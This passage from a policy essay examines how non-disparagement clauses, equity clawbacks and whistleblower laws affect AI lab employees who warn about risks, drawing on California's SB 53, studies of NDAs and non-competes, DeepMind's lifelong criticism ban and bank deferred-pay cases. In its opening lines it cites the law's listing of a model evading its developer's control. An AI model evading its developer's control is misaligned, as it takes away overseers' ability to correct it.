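The act defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must be of a listed type, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

This goes further than older laws because it covers dangers that may not break any rule. But it protects only employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That excludes contractors, and it may exclude an engineer who trains models and notices something alarming. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. The law also protects disclosures only to the state's attorney general, federal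 authorities, and people inside the company who have authority over the employee or the power to deal with the problem.

An employee who sues under the act must show that her report contributed to the action taken against her. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report. This burden of proof matters for equity because many plans cancel shares on dismissal for cause, and the reason for a dismissal is often disputed. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male employee and that her objections had nothing to do with the dismissal. She denies the accusation. Neither outsiders nor colleagues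 deciding whether to speak up can tell who is right.

SB 53 may not last in its present form. In June 2026 two members of Congress released a draft bill that would suspend state laws on AI model development for three years (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). A rule about employment contracts may not count as a law on model development, but AI companies would have a reason to argue that it does.

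The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) has been before Congress since Senator Grassley and five colleagues introduced it on 15 May 2025. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, a much larger group than SB 53 covers. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) explains that they could report security failures that might let outsiders steal AI technology, breaches of federal law, and a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to the public. So the bill too would protect warnings about conduct that is dangerous but lawful.

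The bill has bipartisan support, and 22 groups signed a letter backing it. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* gives restrictive severance agreements and NDAs as a main reason for the bill. In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. The bill was still pending in early November, and it won't protect anyone until it passes.

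AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, thinks the bill should go further and copy Rule 21F-17. As drafted, the bill's remedies come after a person has suffered retaliation and won her case. A direct ban on agreements that discourage reporting would let the authorities act against the clause itself, before anyone had risked her savings by defying it. This argument is strong for equity, because if the threat of losing it keeps an employee silent, there is no retaliation to punish.

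The EU's general whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It covers contractors, shareholders and former staff as well as employees, and nobody can waive its protections. It also protects public disclosure, for example when official channels have failed to act on a report in time, or when there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public. A whistleblower must still be reporting a breach of the law. But the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so careless testing that would be lawful in most of the United States may be a breach in the EU. An engineer in San Francisco who works on a model sold in France would find it harder to claim this protection.

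### Who is still exposed

Suppose a researcher in San Francisco trains models and has no safety role. She thinks her company's tests of whether its models would help with biological weapons are too weak, though they satisfy every law. If she tells the attorney general, SB 53 probably doesn't cover her because she doesn't work on safety. California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, doesn't either, because it protects only reports of suspected illegality. If she moved to the safety team, SB 53 could protect her report to the attorney general, but not an interview with a newspaper.

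The *Right to Warn* letter described this gap in 2024, and Sayidali and colleagues were still describing it two years later. The missing protection is for the most useful kind of warning, at least for a technology that develops faster than the rules. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned before SB 53 became law, recommended whistleblower protections because the public knows so little about how the companies test their models. A law that covers only reports to officials helps the government learn more but may leave the public no better informed.

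There are good reasons to restrict public disclosure more than disclosure to officials. A newspaper can't keep a dangerous method secret as an official can, and an employee may be wrong about a test she only partly understands. But neither reason justifies letting a company take her shares over an opinion that reveals no secrets.

### One clause in three places

Suppose a company puts this in every grant:

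*If the Company determines, during employment or within two years afterwards, that the Participant has disparaged the Company, disclosed Confidential Information to any third party, or worked for a Competitor, it may cancel all of her shares, vested or unvested, and recover the proceeds of any she has sold.*

The engineer resigns with 10,000 vested shares. She has already lost her unvested shares, so the clause affects only the vested ones. The table gives the likely result in each place, assuming she lives and works there and its law governs the grant.

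| What she does next | California | Delaware | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joins a rival | Void | Probably enforceable | Uncertain; may have to be reasonable |
| Reports suspected securities fraud to the regulator | Unlawful to enforce | Unlawful to enforce | Void |
| Tells a newspaper about a lawful but dangerous test | Shares probably safe, under wage law | Probably enforceable | Void if she meets the conditions for going to the press |
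| Calls the managers careless, using public facts | Shares probably safe, under wage law | Probably enforceable | Uncertain |
| Sells secret files | Shares probably safe, but the company can sue her | Probably enforceable | Probably enforceable |

In California, the clause fails mainly because it takes back vested shares, which are probably wages. The ban on taking back wages applies whatever the employee has done, so it protects an employee who steals from the company as well as one who criticizes it. The company would have to sue the thief and collect what a court awarded. Wage law would protect the critic much less if the company instead threatened to withhold a discretionary benefit, such as access to a tender offer. The clause also lacks the notice that the Silenced No More Act requires, and its competition trigger exposes the company to claims for damages.

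In Delaware, the company could probably take the shares in most of these cases. This is a guess, because it extends rulings about competition to speech, but the courts' respect for contracts makes it a reasonable one. The clause would still break federal law, because "any third party" includes the SEC. The company could face a penalty for writing the clause even if it never cancelled a share.

In the UK, section 43J voids only the part of the clause that would prevent protected disclosures. The rest must still pass two older tests, the restraint of trade doctrine and the rule against penalties. In *Wyatt v Kreglinger and Fernau* (1933), the Court of Appeal applied the first and refused to enforce a pension that depended on a retired man staying out of the wool trade, though later courts have sometimes accepted clauses under which an employee who leaves loses a bonus. In *Cavendish Square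 v Makdessi* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sanction for breaking a contract is an unenforceable penalty if it is out of all proportion to the innocent party's legitimate interest. It still let a buyer withhold large deferred payments from a businessman who had competed with the company he sold. A lab could easily show a legitimate interest in preventing the sale of its secrets, but would find it much harder to justify taking 10,000 earned shares from someone who criticised it in one interview.

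## Testing whether the clause silences people who should speak

A clause that no court would enforce can still keep people quiet, because employees who obey it don't find out that they would have won in court. This effect is hard to measure because there is no record of the warnings people didn't give. Economists have tried to get around this by comparing employees who had more reason to stay silent with those who had less. None of the three main studies covered AI companies.

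### Stock options and whistleblowers

Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, asked whether companies that misstate their accounts use stock options to discourage ordinary staff from reporting the misstatements. They examined 663 American firms whose shareholders had brought class actions over misreporting between 1996 and 2011. According to AthensCEO's *New Research from Columbia Business School Explains Why There Are So Few* (2016), these firms accounted for 784 cases and 1,243 years of alleged violations. The researchers compared them with every other firm in a standard database of executive pay.

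Posner (2016), writing on the law firm Cooley's blog, reports that the accused firms granted ordinary staff options on an average of 2.49% of their shares while the misreporting lasted, compared with 1.62% at the other firms. The accused firms had granted 2.17% beforehand, and they granted only 1.67% once the violations were public. Among the accused firms, those without a whistleblower had granted 78% more than those with one (2.44% compared with 1.37%).

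The options had this effect without a clause, because an employee who exposes a fraud loses money when the share price falls. If an engineer holds $2 million in shares and her disclosure cuts the price by 20%, she loses $400,000. Anonymity wouldn't help her, because the price falls whoever gave the information. Anonymity can protect her from losing a contractual hostage, because the company has to find out who spoke before it can take anything.

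The evidence is weaker than the 78% suggests. Morris (2017), in *Researchers Find Companies Issue More Stock Options When They're Committing Fraud*, points out that all the firms in the sample had faced accusations, so the sample leaves out any that bought silence successfully. Only about 10% of the firms had whistleblowers, so the comparison depends on fewer than 70 firms. Growth could also explain the result, since a fast-growing company might grant more options and have more contented staff. Call and colleagues called their evidence circumstantial because they couldn't observe why anyone stayed silent. Sloan agreed in *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* and found the evidence puzzling in several respects. Nearly all the cases also predate the SEC's current rewards for whistleblowers, which began in August 2011 and can reach 30% of the penalties it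 collects.

The result probably applies to an AI company that deceives its investors, since its staff may have most of their wealth in its shares. It is less clear that it applies to safety warnings, because a researcher who tells a newspaper that a test was too weak may not affect the share price. If the price doesn't move, she has nothing to lose as a shareholder unless the company can take her shares.

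### What employees wrote after the law changed

Sockin, Sojourner and Starr (2022) studied something closer to an experiment in *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*. In 2019 and early 2020, new laws in California, New Jersey and Illinois stopped employers from using NDAs to hide unlawful conduct at work, though New Jersey's law covered only discrimination, retaliation and harassment. Sockin and colleagues counted non-disparagement clauses as NDAs because companies often write the two together.

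They studied about 3.65 million reviews from Glassdoor, where employees rate their employers anonymously. Reviews in the three states might have changed for other reasons, such as the #MeToo movement or new rules on harassment. So they measured how the gap in reviews between industries where NDAs are common and those where they are less common changed after the laws, and compared that with the change in other states. Their figures on NDAs came from a survey of 33,000 workers. The share of workers with NDAs ranged from 41% in construction to 70% in professional, scientific and technical services.

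The final version appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, and the Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026) summarises it. Average ratings fell by about 6%. Reviewers wrote about 8% more on the drawbacks of their jobs and no more on the advantages. Mentions of harassment rose by 24%, a small change in absolute terms because fewer than 2% of reviews in the 2022 version mentioned it.

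In the 2022 version, people who left poor reviews also became about 23% less likely to hide their identity by concealing their job title. Sexual harassment complaints to the federal agency responsible rose by 26%, though the increase among women alone was not statistically significant. Inspections following workplace safety complaints also seemed to rise, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance.

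Sockin and colleagues think people had become more willing to describe their workplaces, not that the workplaces had become worse. Press coverage may have contributed, because the effect on ratings shrank by about a fifth when the researchers controlled for news about NDAs.

Few of these workers are likely to have had much equity at stake, so this is good evidence that a promise of silence can work without a hostage. The evidence applies most directly to complaints about how a lab treats its staff. An AI researcher who wants to warn the public about a model usually needs to give her name and credentials to be taken seriously, so she takes a bigger risk than an anonymous reviewer, and a broad clause might suppress more of what she would say. But the three laws freed people to talk only about unlawful conduct, so the study can't show how many warnings about lawful but dangerous conduct went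 unspoken.

Ratings fell mostly at firms that already had low ones, which made good employers easier to recognise. In AI too, a careful lab loses out when staff at a careless rival keep quiet, because recruits and customers can't tell the two labs apart.

### Why void clauses still change behaviour

Californian courts won't enforce non-competes, yet companies there use them about as often as companies elsewhere. Starr, Prescott and Bishara (2020), in *The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts*, used a survey of about 11,500 American workers to test whether non-competes affect behavior even where courts won't enforce them. Employees with non-competes changed jobs less often, and were more likely to avoid competitors when they did move, whether or not their state enforced the clauses.

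Employees' beliefs about the law predicted their behaviour better than the law itself did. Those who expected a lawsuit, or thought a court would side with the company, were more likely to say the non-compete had led them to decline a competitor's offer. In an earlier draft, *Noncompetes and Employee Mobility* (2018), over 40% of the employees surveyed said a non-compete had been a factor in turning down such an offer. Reminders from the employer seemed to matter even more than beliefs. Employees whose company had reminded them of the clause were 39 percentage points more likely to say it had led them to turn down an offer.

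According to Jotwell, which reviews legal scholarship, a companion paper by Prescott and Starr found that about 70% of employees in states that do not enforce non-competes wrongly believed that their state did. Employers also seem to remind employees of non-competes more often when they could not enforce them in court. Among employees with an offer from a competitor, 71% of those with an unenforceable non-compete had received a reminder, compared with about a third of the others.

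These are correlations from a survey, and a company may send reminders mainly to people it already expects to leave. About two thirds of those who had ever signed a non-compete said it had never affected a decision to move. More education doesn't seem to prevent non-competes from influencing people. In the 2018 draft, about 41% of signatories with more than a bachelor's degree said a non-compete had influenced at least one such decision, compared with 30% of all signatories.

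The effect may be stronger on speech than on changing jobs. A rival that wants to hire an engineer can tell her that her non-compete is void and pay for a lawyer if she is sued. A critic usually has nobody with the same incentive to tell her that a clause is void. In 2024, OpenAI emailed departing staff that not signing could affect their equity. Those emails were the same kind of reminder, with far more money at stake.

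### A lifelong ban at Google DeepMind

Some British staff at Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, have contracts that forbid them to criticise Google for life, even after they leave. The ban is not reported to involve any threat to their equity.

The clause drew public attention on 21 October 2026, when Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, told the BBC that she had resigned over Google's growing work with the American and Israeli militaries. She said her contract in principle barred her from criticising the company for life, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. Glavcom's *Працівники Google заявили про заборону говорити про ризики ШІ* reports that she had worked at Google for three years and broke the ban because she thought the public should know what the company was doing.

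On the same day, Andreas Kirsch published the clause from a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024. He was a senior research scientist who had left earlier that month, also over military work. He wrote that the clause forbade "any criticism forever" and made no exception for protected disclosures. He said that he had raised this in a formal disclosure in September and that nothing had changed. Section 43J of the Employment Rights Act would void the clause insofar as it prevented such a disclosure, but an employee who read only the contract wouldn't know that.

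After Liguori's interview, other British staff checked their contracts and some found the same ban. Dozens joined a discussion on an internal messaging platform, where a few posted an emoji reading "1984". Two current employees spoke anonymously to the Washington Post. One said, in a passage NDTV quotes, that disclosures by staff are often "the only way that people find out about the harms".

Google responded on 30 October, when an executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who had left. On 3 November a spokesperson said that Google had recently changed its terms for new hires, so that the ban on criticising the company would apply only while they worked there. Existing contracts still contain the lifelong ban.

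The protesters want Google to amend those contracts too, which would bind it more firmly than a statement of intent. The limit to new hires excludes the employees who know the most. Someone who joined in 2020 knows far more about how Google built and tested its current models than someone who joins next month, but only the newcomer is sure to be free to criticise the company after leaving.

### Separating the promise from the hostage

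DeepMind's parent company, Alphabet, is publicly traded, so a former employee can sell her vested shares without the company's help. DeepMind is therefore a rough comparison for OpenAI before May 2024, when a departing employee faced both a ban on criticism and a threat to her equity.

Let c be what it costs a former employee to break her promise even if nobody touches her shares. It includes legal fees, harm to her career and the discomfort of going back on her word. If V is the value she puts on speaking, she speaks when

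V > c + pH

Suppose c is $100,000 and the hostage adds an expected loss of $1.9 million, as in the earlier example of the critic. A person who values speaking at $300,000 would speak if she were bound only by the promise, but would stay silent with the hostage added. A person who values it at $50,000 would stay silent in both cases. Removing the hostage lets people who feel strongly speak, but those with milder concerns stay silent until the company gives up the promise as well. Milder concerns can still be useful to the public, especially if many people share them.

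The DeepMind case doesn't show how large each group is. Liguori and Kirsch spoke under their own names, as one would expect if the promise was the only obstacle and they felt strongly. Nobody knows how many others wanted to speak and didn't. The two employees who stayed anonymous still work at Google, so they may have been protecting their jobs. The companies also differ in other ways, including the law that governs their contracts.

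Some staff had to look up the clause in October, so they had evidently forgotten it or never noticed it, and it can't have silenced them before then. The publicity may briefly have made them more cautious, as employers' reminders about non-competes seem to do, until Google said it wouldn't enforce the ban.

A company can also use a hostage to get the promise in the first place. OpenAI needed one because it asked for the promise when people were leaving and had no other reason to give it. DeepMind's staff accepted the ban with their contracts, when they wanted the job. A company can therefore impose a lifelong ban without threatening anybody's shares if it does so early enough.

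### What the companies changed after 2024

Anthropic, like OpenAI, had used non-disparagement terms. In July 2024, after a discussion on LessWrong, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged there that the company had routinely put them in its severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said that Anthropic had never tied them to vested equity, that it had been removing them since June, and that people who had signed were free to say so. He added that the company would not enforce the old terms against anyone who raised safety concerns.

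Someone who refused to sign Anthropic's severance agreement lost the severance pay but kept the shares she already had, which is much less coercive than OpenAI's arrangement. But if she signed and kept quiet, the public lost just as much. McCandlish also admitted that some agreements were unclear about whether people could reveal they had signed, so outsiders couldn't always tell who had.

Anthropic made a more formal commitment in October 2024, in a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety rules. It promised not to impose non-disparagement obligations that could discourage current or former employees or candidates from publicly raising safety concerns about the company. It also said that any non-disparagement clause it did offer would let people disclose that the clause existed. The commitment goes further than most whistleblower laws because it protects people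 who speak publicly, even about lawful conduct. However, Anthropic can rewrite the policy, and people could disagree about what counts as a safety concern. For example, Liguori's objection to military work might not qualify at a company with the same rule.

OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in the same month. The policy gives staff several ways to report a problem inside the company, including an anonymous hotline, and prohibits retaliation against people who report in good faith. This helps an employee who wants managers to fix something, but does little for a researcher who has already tried the hotline and wants to talk to a newspaper. That researcher depends on OpenAI's separate decision to drop its non-disparagement clauses.

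The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, compared seven developers in the summer 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index*. Of the seven, only OpenAI had by then published its full whistleblowing policy, and it did so after the scandal over its departure agreements. Outsiders can compare a published policy with the contracts people sign, but they can't tell from it whether staff trust the policy.

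### People who spoke anyway

IBTimes UK reports that researchers from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have resigned publicly in recent months over the dangers of AI. These resignations are good evidence that AI companies have not silenced their employees completely.

Cases of people speaking out are weaker evidence that the clauses do no harm, because those who speak may be the ones with the least to lose. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic before any of his shares had vested. Liguori faced no reported threat to her equity. Kokotajlo is an exception, since he expected to lose most of his family's wealth, but very few critics will speak if they have to give up that much.

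Open letters show that many current employees will take a public position. Clubic's *Comment les chercheurs de Google se battent pour révéler au monde* reports that nearly 1,000 employees of Google and OpenAI signed a joint letter against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons in March 2026. In July, more than 1,200 employees of OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic called for a collective slowdown in AI development in the letter *Pacing the Frontier*.

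Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the July letter, so it is weak evidence of whether an employee could safely say that her own managers had rushed a particular test. An employee who signs a statement her employer supports is hardly disparaging the company, and we would expect her to sign whether or not a clause prevented her from criticising it. She also runs less risk as one of 1,200 signatories than she would alone, and she reveals nothing about what happens inside her own lab. The letter does show that these two companies tolerate public discussion of whether the whole industry is moving too fast.

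The March letter is a somewhat better test, since both companies made agreements with the American military early in 2026. But Google says its agreement rules out domestic mass surveillance and the autonomous selection of targets without proper human control, so the Google employees who signed may not have been contradicting company policy. A statement that named one company and accused it of something it denied would be more informative than either letter.

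### The companies' case for confidentiality

The companies have good reasons to keep some things secret. A detailed account of how a model's safeguards failed could help someone defeat them. Training methods are valuable, and if a former employee describes them to a rival, it is hard to prove where the rival got them. Engineers also need to criticise each other's work frankly. If they expected any internal message to appear in a newspaper, they might put fewer doubts in writing, and then the safety team would learn less.

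Spider's Web's *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026) is sympathetic to the DeepMind protesters but concedes that criticising her employer doesn't make an employee impartial. She may misjudge a risk, lack some of the context, or simply disagree with a lawful decision. The article argues for a middle course between complete silence and a public leak after every internal dispute.

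These arguments support an NDA that protects specified information, but not a ban on opinions, since an engineer can call her former managers careless without revealing how a safeguard works. The companies' best argument for restricting opinions is that people take an insider's criticism seriously because they assume she has seen something they haven't. If she hints at secret evidence, the company may be unable to answer without revealing it, which is unfair. But an independent reviewer who can see the evidence in confidence would deal with this problem better than a lifelong ban, and would also help when the critic is right.

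Google says that it has always encouraged open discussion of safety and that staff can take concerns to senior leaders. Internal channels are often the best place to start because managers can fix a faulty test faster than a journalist can, but these channels work less well when the concern is about the managers themselves.

### What an outside reviewer could check

A reviewer can learn a good deal from the paperwork and a few counts, without asking anyone to reveal a secret.

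| What to examine | Answers that suggest pressure |
|---|---|
| Time to sign | A few days, with no extensions |
| Secrecy | Leavers can't say that the agreement exists |
| Cost of refusing | Shares already earned, or access to share sales |
| Exceptions | Absent, or too technical for someone without a lawyer |
| Messages to leavers | Reminders about equity or lawsuits |
| Reforms | New contracts only, with a statement of intent for old ones |
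| Refusals | None, in a large group |

Some of these answers can have innocent explanations. A week is enough time for an employee to consider a small severance payment, though hardly enough to decide whether to give up most of their savings. Secrecy about the agreement itself is harder to excuse. A company may need to hide how much it paid someone, but hiding that it banned them from criticizing it mainly prevents outsiders from interpreting their silence.

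The absence of refusals is stronger evidence of pressure in a large group than in a small one. Suppose 5% of leavers would refuse to sign if free to choose. In a group of 20, there would be a 36% chance that nobody refused, so finding no refusals would mean little. In a group of 100, the chance drops to about 0.6%, and a reviewer who found no refusals would have good reason to suspect pressure. But the 5% is only a guess, and a company that asks for a harmless promise may see no refusals without pressuring anyone. The reviewer should read the promise before counting signatures, and find out whether people who refused kept their shares and could still sell them.

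It also helps to compare refusal rates by the size of the stake. If departing employees with $50,000 in vested shares often refuse to sign and those with $2 million almost never do, the equity is probably persuading people to sign. The comparison is more reliable if it accounts for their other wealth, since losing $2 million matters less to someone who has already sold $30 million in shares.

When a company releases its former staff from a ban on criticising it, a reviewer could count how many of them criticise the company publicly in the year before and the year after, and make the same count at a company that changed nothing. This would be a small version of what Sockin and colleagues did with Glassdoor. The reviewer could also record how many critics give their names. If former employees of one lab nearly always speak anonymously, while those of similar labs don't, the reviewer should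 ask the anonymous critics what they think would happen if they were identified.

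## Testing whether the clause restrains rogue insiders

A clause that keeps some warnings from the public might still be worth having if it stopped someone from stealing a dangerous model. There is little direct evidence from AI companies, which are young and publish little about theft by their own staff. Banking has a longer record, because regulators there have used deferred pay to control people who can do great damage.

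### Dudley's performance bond

Between 2008 and 2014, the largest American banks incurred well over $100 billion in fines, and their shareholders paid nearly all of it. William Dudley, then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, thought the staff responsible should bear more of the loss. In *Enhancing Financial Stability by Improving Culture in the Financial Services Industry* (2014), he proposed that banks hold back part of the pay of senior managers and other staff whose decisions could put the bank at risk, as a debt owed to them. None of it would vest for the first five years, and it would then vest in equal parts over the next five. If the bank had to pay a large fine, a sizeable part would come out of this deferred pay. Dudley compared the arrangement to a tenant's security deposit and called it a performance bond.

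He wanted ten years because crimes take longer to come to light than bad trades, and the penalties come later still. A bank knows the result of a risky trade when it closes the trade, so it only has to hold the trader's pay until shortly after.

Dudley's bond would still bind employees after they resigned, whereas an engineer loses her unvested shares the day she leaves. Everyone in the pool would also lose money when the bank paid for one person's crime, and Dudley expected this to make colleagues watch each other and raise problems early.

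That seems right for an offence that colleagues can still prevent. Once the offence has happened, reporting it may bring the fine. A manager with a $2 million bond who discovers an old fraud, and thinks there is a 30% chance that it will come out anyway, expects to lose $600,000 by keeping quiet. She has a financial reason to report it only if reporting would cost her less than that. Dudley wanted the authorities to penalise banks less if they report themselves promptly, but the discount would have to be very large.

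He also blamed the trouble on the culture of the banks rather than on a few rogue traders. One of his examples was the rigging of LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate, in which traders colluded with the people who submitted the figures. His bond is designed for wrongdoing that colleagues can see and tolerate, and they are much less likely to notice a lone thief who hides his actions from them.

For younger staff with little deferred pay, Dudley suggested using their future in the industry as the hostage instead. They earn more in finance than they could elsewhere, so a permanent ban would cost them a great deal. AI researchers also earn far more in their field than outside it, and a ban would cost them more than losing one company's shares. But a blacklist shared by the laboratories would deter critics from speaking out at least as much as it would deter thieves.

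### How long British banks hold pay

In October 2025, British regulators cut the minimum deferral period for bankers' bonuses to four years for everyone covered by the rules and let the money vest gradually from the start. Some senior managers previously had to wait up to seven years, then another six to twelve months before they could sell bonuses paid in shares, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *PRA and FCA announce changes to banker bonuses for 2025*.

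The Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS21/25* (2025) supports this, reporting that in recent years firms discovered about 70% of the bad outcomes of risk-taking within four years of the decision, but less than half within three. The table applies those figures to an award that vests in four equal yearly parts. The split between the first three years is invented.

| Year after the decision | Bad outcomes discovered | Share of the award still held |
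|---|---|---|
| First | 15% | 100% |
| Second | 15% | 75% |
| Third | 15% | 50% |
| Fourth | 25% | 25% |
| Later | 30% | none |

On average, the bank would still hold only about 40% of the award when it discovered the problem, counting cases it didn't discover in time as zero. If the whole award vested at the end of the fourth year, the average would be 70%. Gradual vesting, which is how most AI equity vests, therefore removes almost half the deterrent effect of the same sum of money.

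The regulators have other ways to close the gap. They expect a bank to freeze all of a person's awards while it investigates her, let it cut awards from years unrelated to the misconduct, and have kept the long clawback periods. The freeze is especially useful because it lets the bank keep the hostage while the facts are still uncertain.

Banks lobbied for the change partly because long deferral made it harder to compete for staff, and AI laboratories face even more of that pressure. But the 70% figure is about risks that went wrong, and nobody knows how long a careful theft stays hidden.

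### Bank chiefs who lost fortunes

The 2008 financial crisis was a severe test of whether a large stake makes people careful. Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, examined the chief executives of 95 American banks. At the end of 2006, the typical chief executive held shares and options in the bank worth more than eight times that year's pay. They mostly kept their shares as the crisis developed. By the end of 2008, they had lost an average of $31.5 million each on shares alone, although the median loss was $5.1 million.

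Banks whose chief executives had more at stake did worse in 2007 and 2008. A stake one standard deviation larger was associated with share returns 9.6 percentage points lower over the two years. Fahlenbrach and Stulz think the executives took risks that they expected to pay off for both themselves and their shareholders.

*Bank Executive Compensation And Capital Requirements Reform* describes the rival view among economists, that pay schemes rewarded executives for taking excessive risks at the expense of long-term shareholders. An executive who has already taken tens of millions out of a bank can lose $30 million in paper wealth and still come out ahead. The two camps disagree about whether the chiefs made a mistake or were well rewarded for gambling, but neither claims that large shareholdings made them cautious.

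None of this was theft, so it doesn't show that hostages fail to deter thieves. But the bank chiefs do resemble one kind of insider, the executive who believes his dangerous plan will succeed. The deterrence condition from earlier depends on his own estimate of the odds. If the true chance of success is 10% and he is sure it is 90%, he will treat the hostage as safe.

### A trader with $20 million to lose

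Kareem Serageldin ran a large bond-trading group at Credit Suisse in London and New York. Between August 2007 and February 2008 his group overstated the value of its mortgage bonds to hide losses. He deliberately deceived his employer and pleaded guilty to it in 2013, though he wasn't a rogue trader in the usual sense, since nobody accused him of making unauthorised trades.

Serageldin's lawyers said he gave up $25.6 million in deferred pay that Credit Suisse held, including about $20 million he had earned before the fraud, according to *Former Credit Suisse Trader Serageldin Gets 30 Months In Jail*, a Reuters report reposted by Amwal Al Ghad. *Former Credit Suisse Managing Director Pleads Guilty* (2013), from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, shows that his awards for 2007 came to about $6.9 million. The bank cancelled $5.2 million of that when it discovered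 the fraud.

If all $6.9 million depended on the false prices, and he expected discovery to cost him both that and the older $20 million, the fraud was worth committing only if he put the chance of the bank catching him below about 26%. He did worry about being caught, and prosecutors quote him telling a colleague in January 2008 that "someone is going to spot this".

American Banker's *Ex-Credit Suisse CDO Chief Sentenced to 2 1/2 Years* reports that he said he found his subordinates falsifying prices and joined in to protect his reputation at the bank, while prosecutors said he wanted bigger bonuses. If he was telling the truth, the $20 million may have made things worse, because a manager who discovers a problem on his own desk could lose his deferred pay by admitting it. An engineer who accidentally exposed part of a model could likewise lose hers by reporting it, so the threat meant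 to deter deliberate leaks would also give her a reason to hide an accidental one.

Credit Suisse also took too much pay in one case. The bank lost $5.5 billion when the investment firm Archegos collapsed in 2021, and it fired at least nine senior people, including Paul Galietto. In February 2026 UBS, which had taken over Credit Suisse, lost its dispute with him and had to hand back $8.7 million in pay, according to Semafor's *Credit Suisse trader fired for Archegos mess wins $8M in back pay*. Each such case weakens the threat of losing pay for other employees.

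### Anthony Levandowski's $120 million

The best-documented technology case concerns Anthony Levandowski, who helped lead Google's self-driving car project, now called Waymo. Google paid him about $120 million in incentives, according to court documents quoted by Fortune (2017).

Waymo alleged that Levandowski took more than 14,000 confidential files in December 2015 and resigned without notice on 27 January 2016, according to KQED's timeline. His new company, Otto, launched publicly in May, and Uber announced in August that it was buying the company. Waymo pointed out in its complaint that the announcement came shortly after Levandowski had received his last multimillion-dollar payment from Google.

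Google still held some of his money for months after he left, but it made the final payment before it knew about the conduct it later alleged. It began arbitration against him in October 2016, and in December a supplier accidentally sent Waymo an email that made the company suspect Uber was using Waymo's designs. If Google had been entitled to hold the final payment for a year after he left, it would still have had the money when that email arrived.

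Google then had to recover money it had already paid Levandowski. Arbitrators found that he and his colleague Lior Ron had competed unfairly and broken their contracts and duty of loyalty, Paresh Dave reported for Reuters. They awarded Google $127 million, according to the Daily Journal's *Top Plaintiffs’ Verdict by Dollar* (2020), with part of it against each man. Interest and legal fees increased what Levandowski owed, and on 4 March 2020 a court confirmed a $179 million judgment against him. He filed for bankruptcy the same day.

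Levandowski had also moved $7 million into a charitable trust in December 2016, two months after the arbitration began. Google and Uber argued that his creditors were entitled to the money, and the trust agreed to return it, according to Keller Benvenutti Kim's *Motion Pursuant to 11 U.S.C. §§ 105(a) and 363(b)* (2022), which his own lawyers filed. The dispute ended only with the settlement described in that motion, six years after he left Google. NYU's *An Alternative to Clawbacks* argues that the possibility of clawbacks hasn't changed the culture of big banks and that Dudley's longer deferral would be a stronger tool. One reason, Levandowski's case suggests, is that it is much easier to withhold money than to recover it.

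The arbitration was about competition and recruiting Google's staff, not theft of technology. In the criminal case, he pleaded guilty to taking a trade secret. A judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison in August 2020 (Fortune, 2020), and President Trump pardoned him the following January, before he had served any of it.

Could the threat of losing $120 million have stopped him? Reports put the price of Otto at $680 million in Uber shares. The shares never paid out, partly because Uber fired him, but in early 2016 he could reasonably have hoped for a gain larger than everything Google had paid him. If he expected to keep it even when caught, no chance of detection would have been high enough. (He could also have founded a rival honestly, and then the gain from taking files was only whatever they added.)

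Uber had also reduced his risk. On 11 April 2016, as part of the deal to buy Otto, it backed a promise to cover certain legal claims against him. Uber later refused to pay, and he sued, but when he signed he had reason to think that someone else would pay if Google brought a claim against him. A rival that can replace an engineer's lost shares can also insure her against a clawback. She then has less to lose, although her hostage looks just as large to outsiders.

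The money may have affected his timing. Waymo hinted that he and Uber waited for Google's last payment before announcing the deal. If so, the deferred pay delayed the announcement by a few months without preventing anything.

### Xuechen Li and Linwei Ding

xAI sued Xuechen Li, one of its early engineers, in August 2025, alleging that he had taken confidential material while leaving for a job at OpenAI and had sold about $7 million of xAI stock shortly before he resigned. xAI also sued OpenAI, and a federal judge dismissed that case for good on 15 June 2026. She ruled that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to take secrets, or that he disclosed any in a presentation he gave while OpenAI was recruiting him, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). The ruling concerned OpenAI's conduct and didn't settle whether Li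 took anything.

If xAI's account is true, the sale is the most important part of it, because the company had probably helped him put $7 million where it could no longer threaten to take it.

Watching everyone who sells shares would be nearly useless for catching thieves, because honest employees also sell, whether to buy a house or to avoid keeping all their savings in one company. If one employee in a thousand is planning a theft, every thief sells his shares first, and half of the honest staff sell too, then only about one seller in 500 is a thief.

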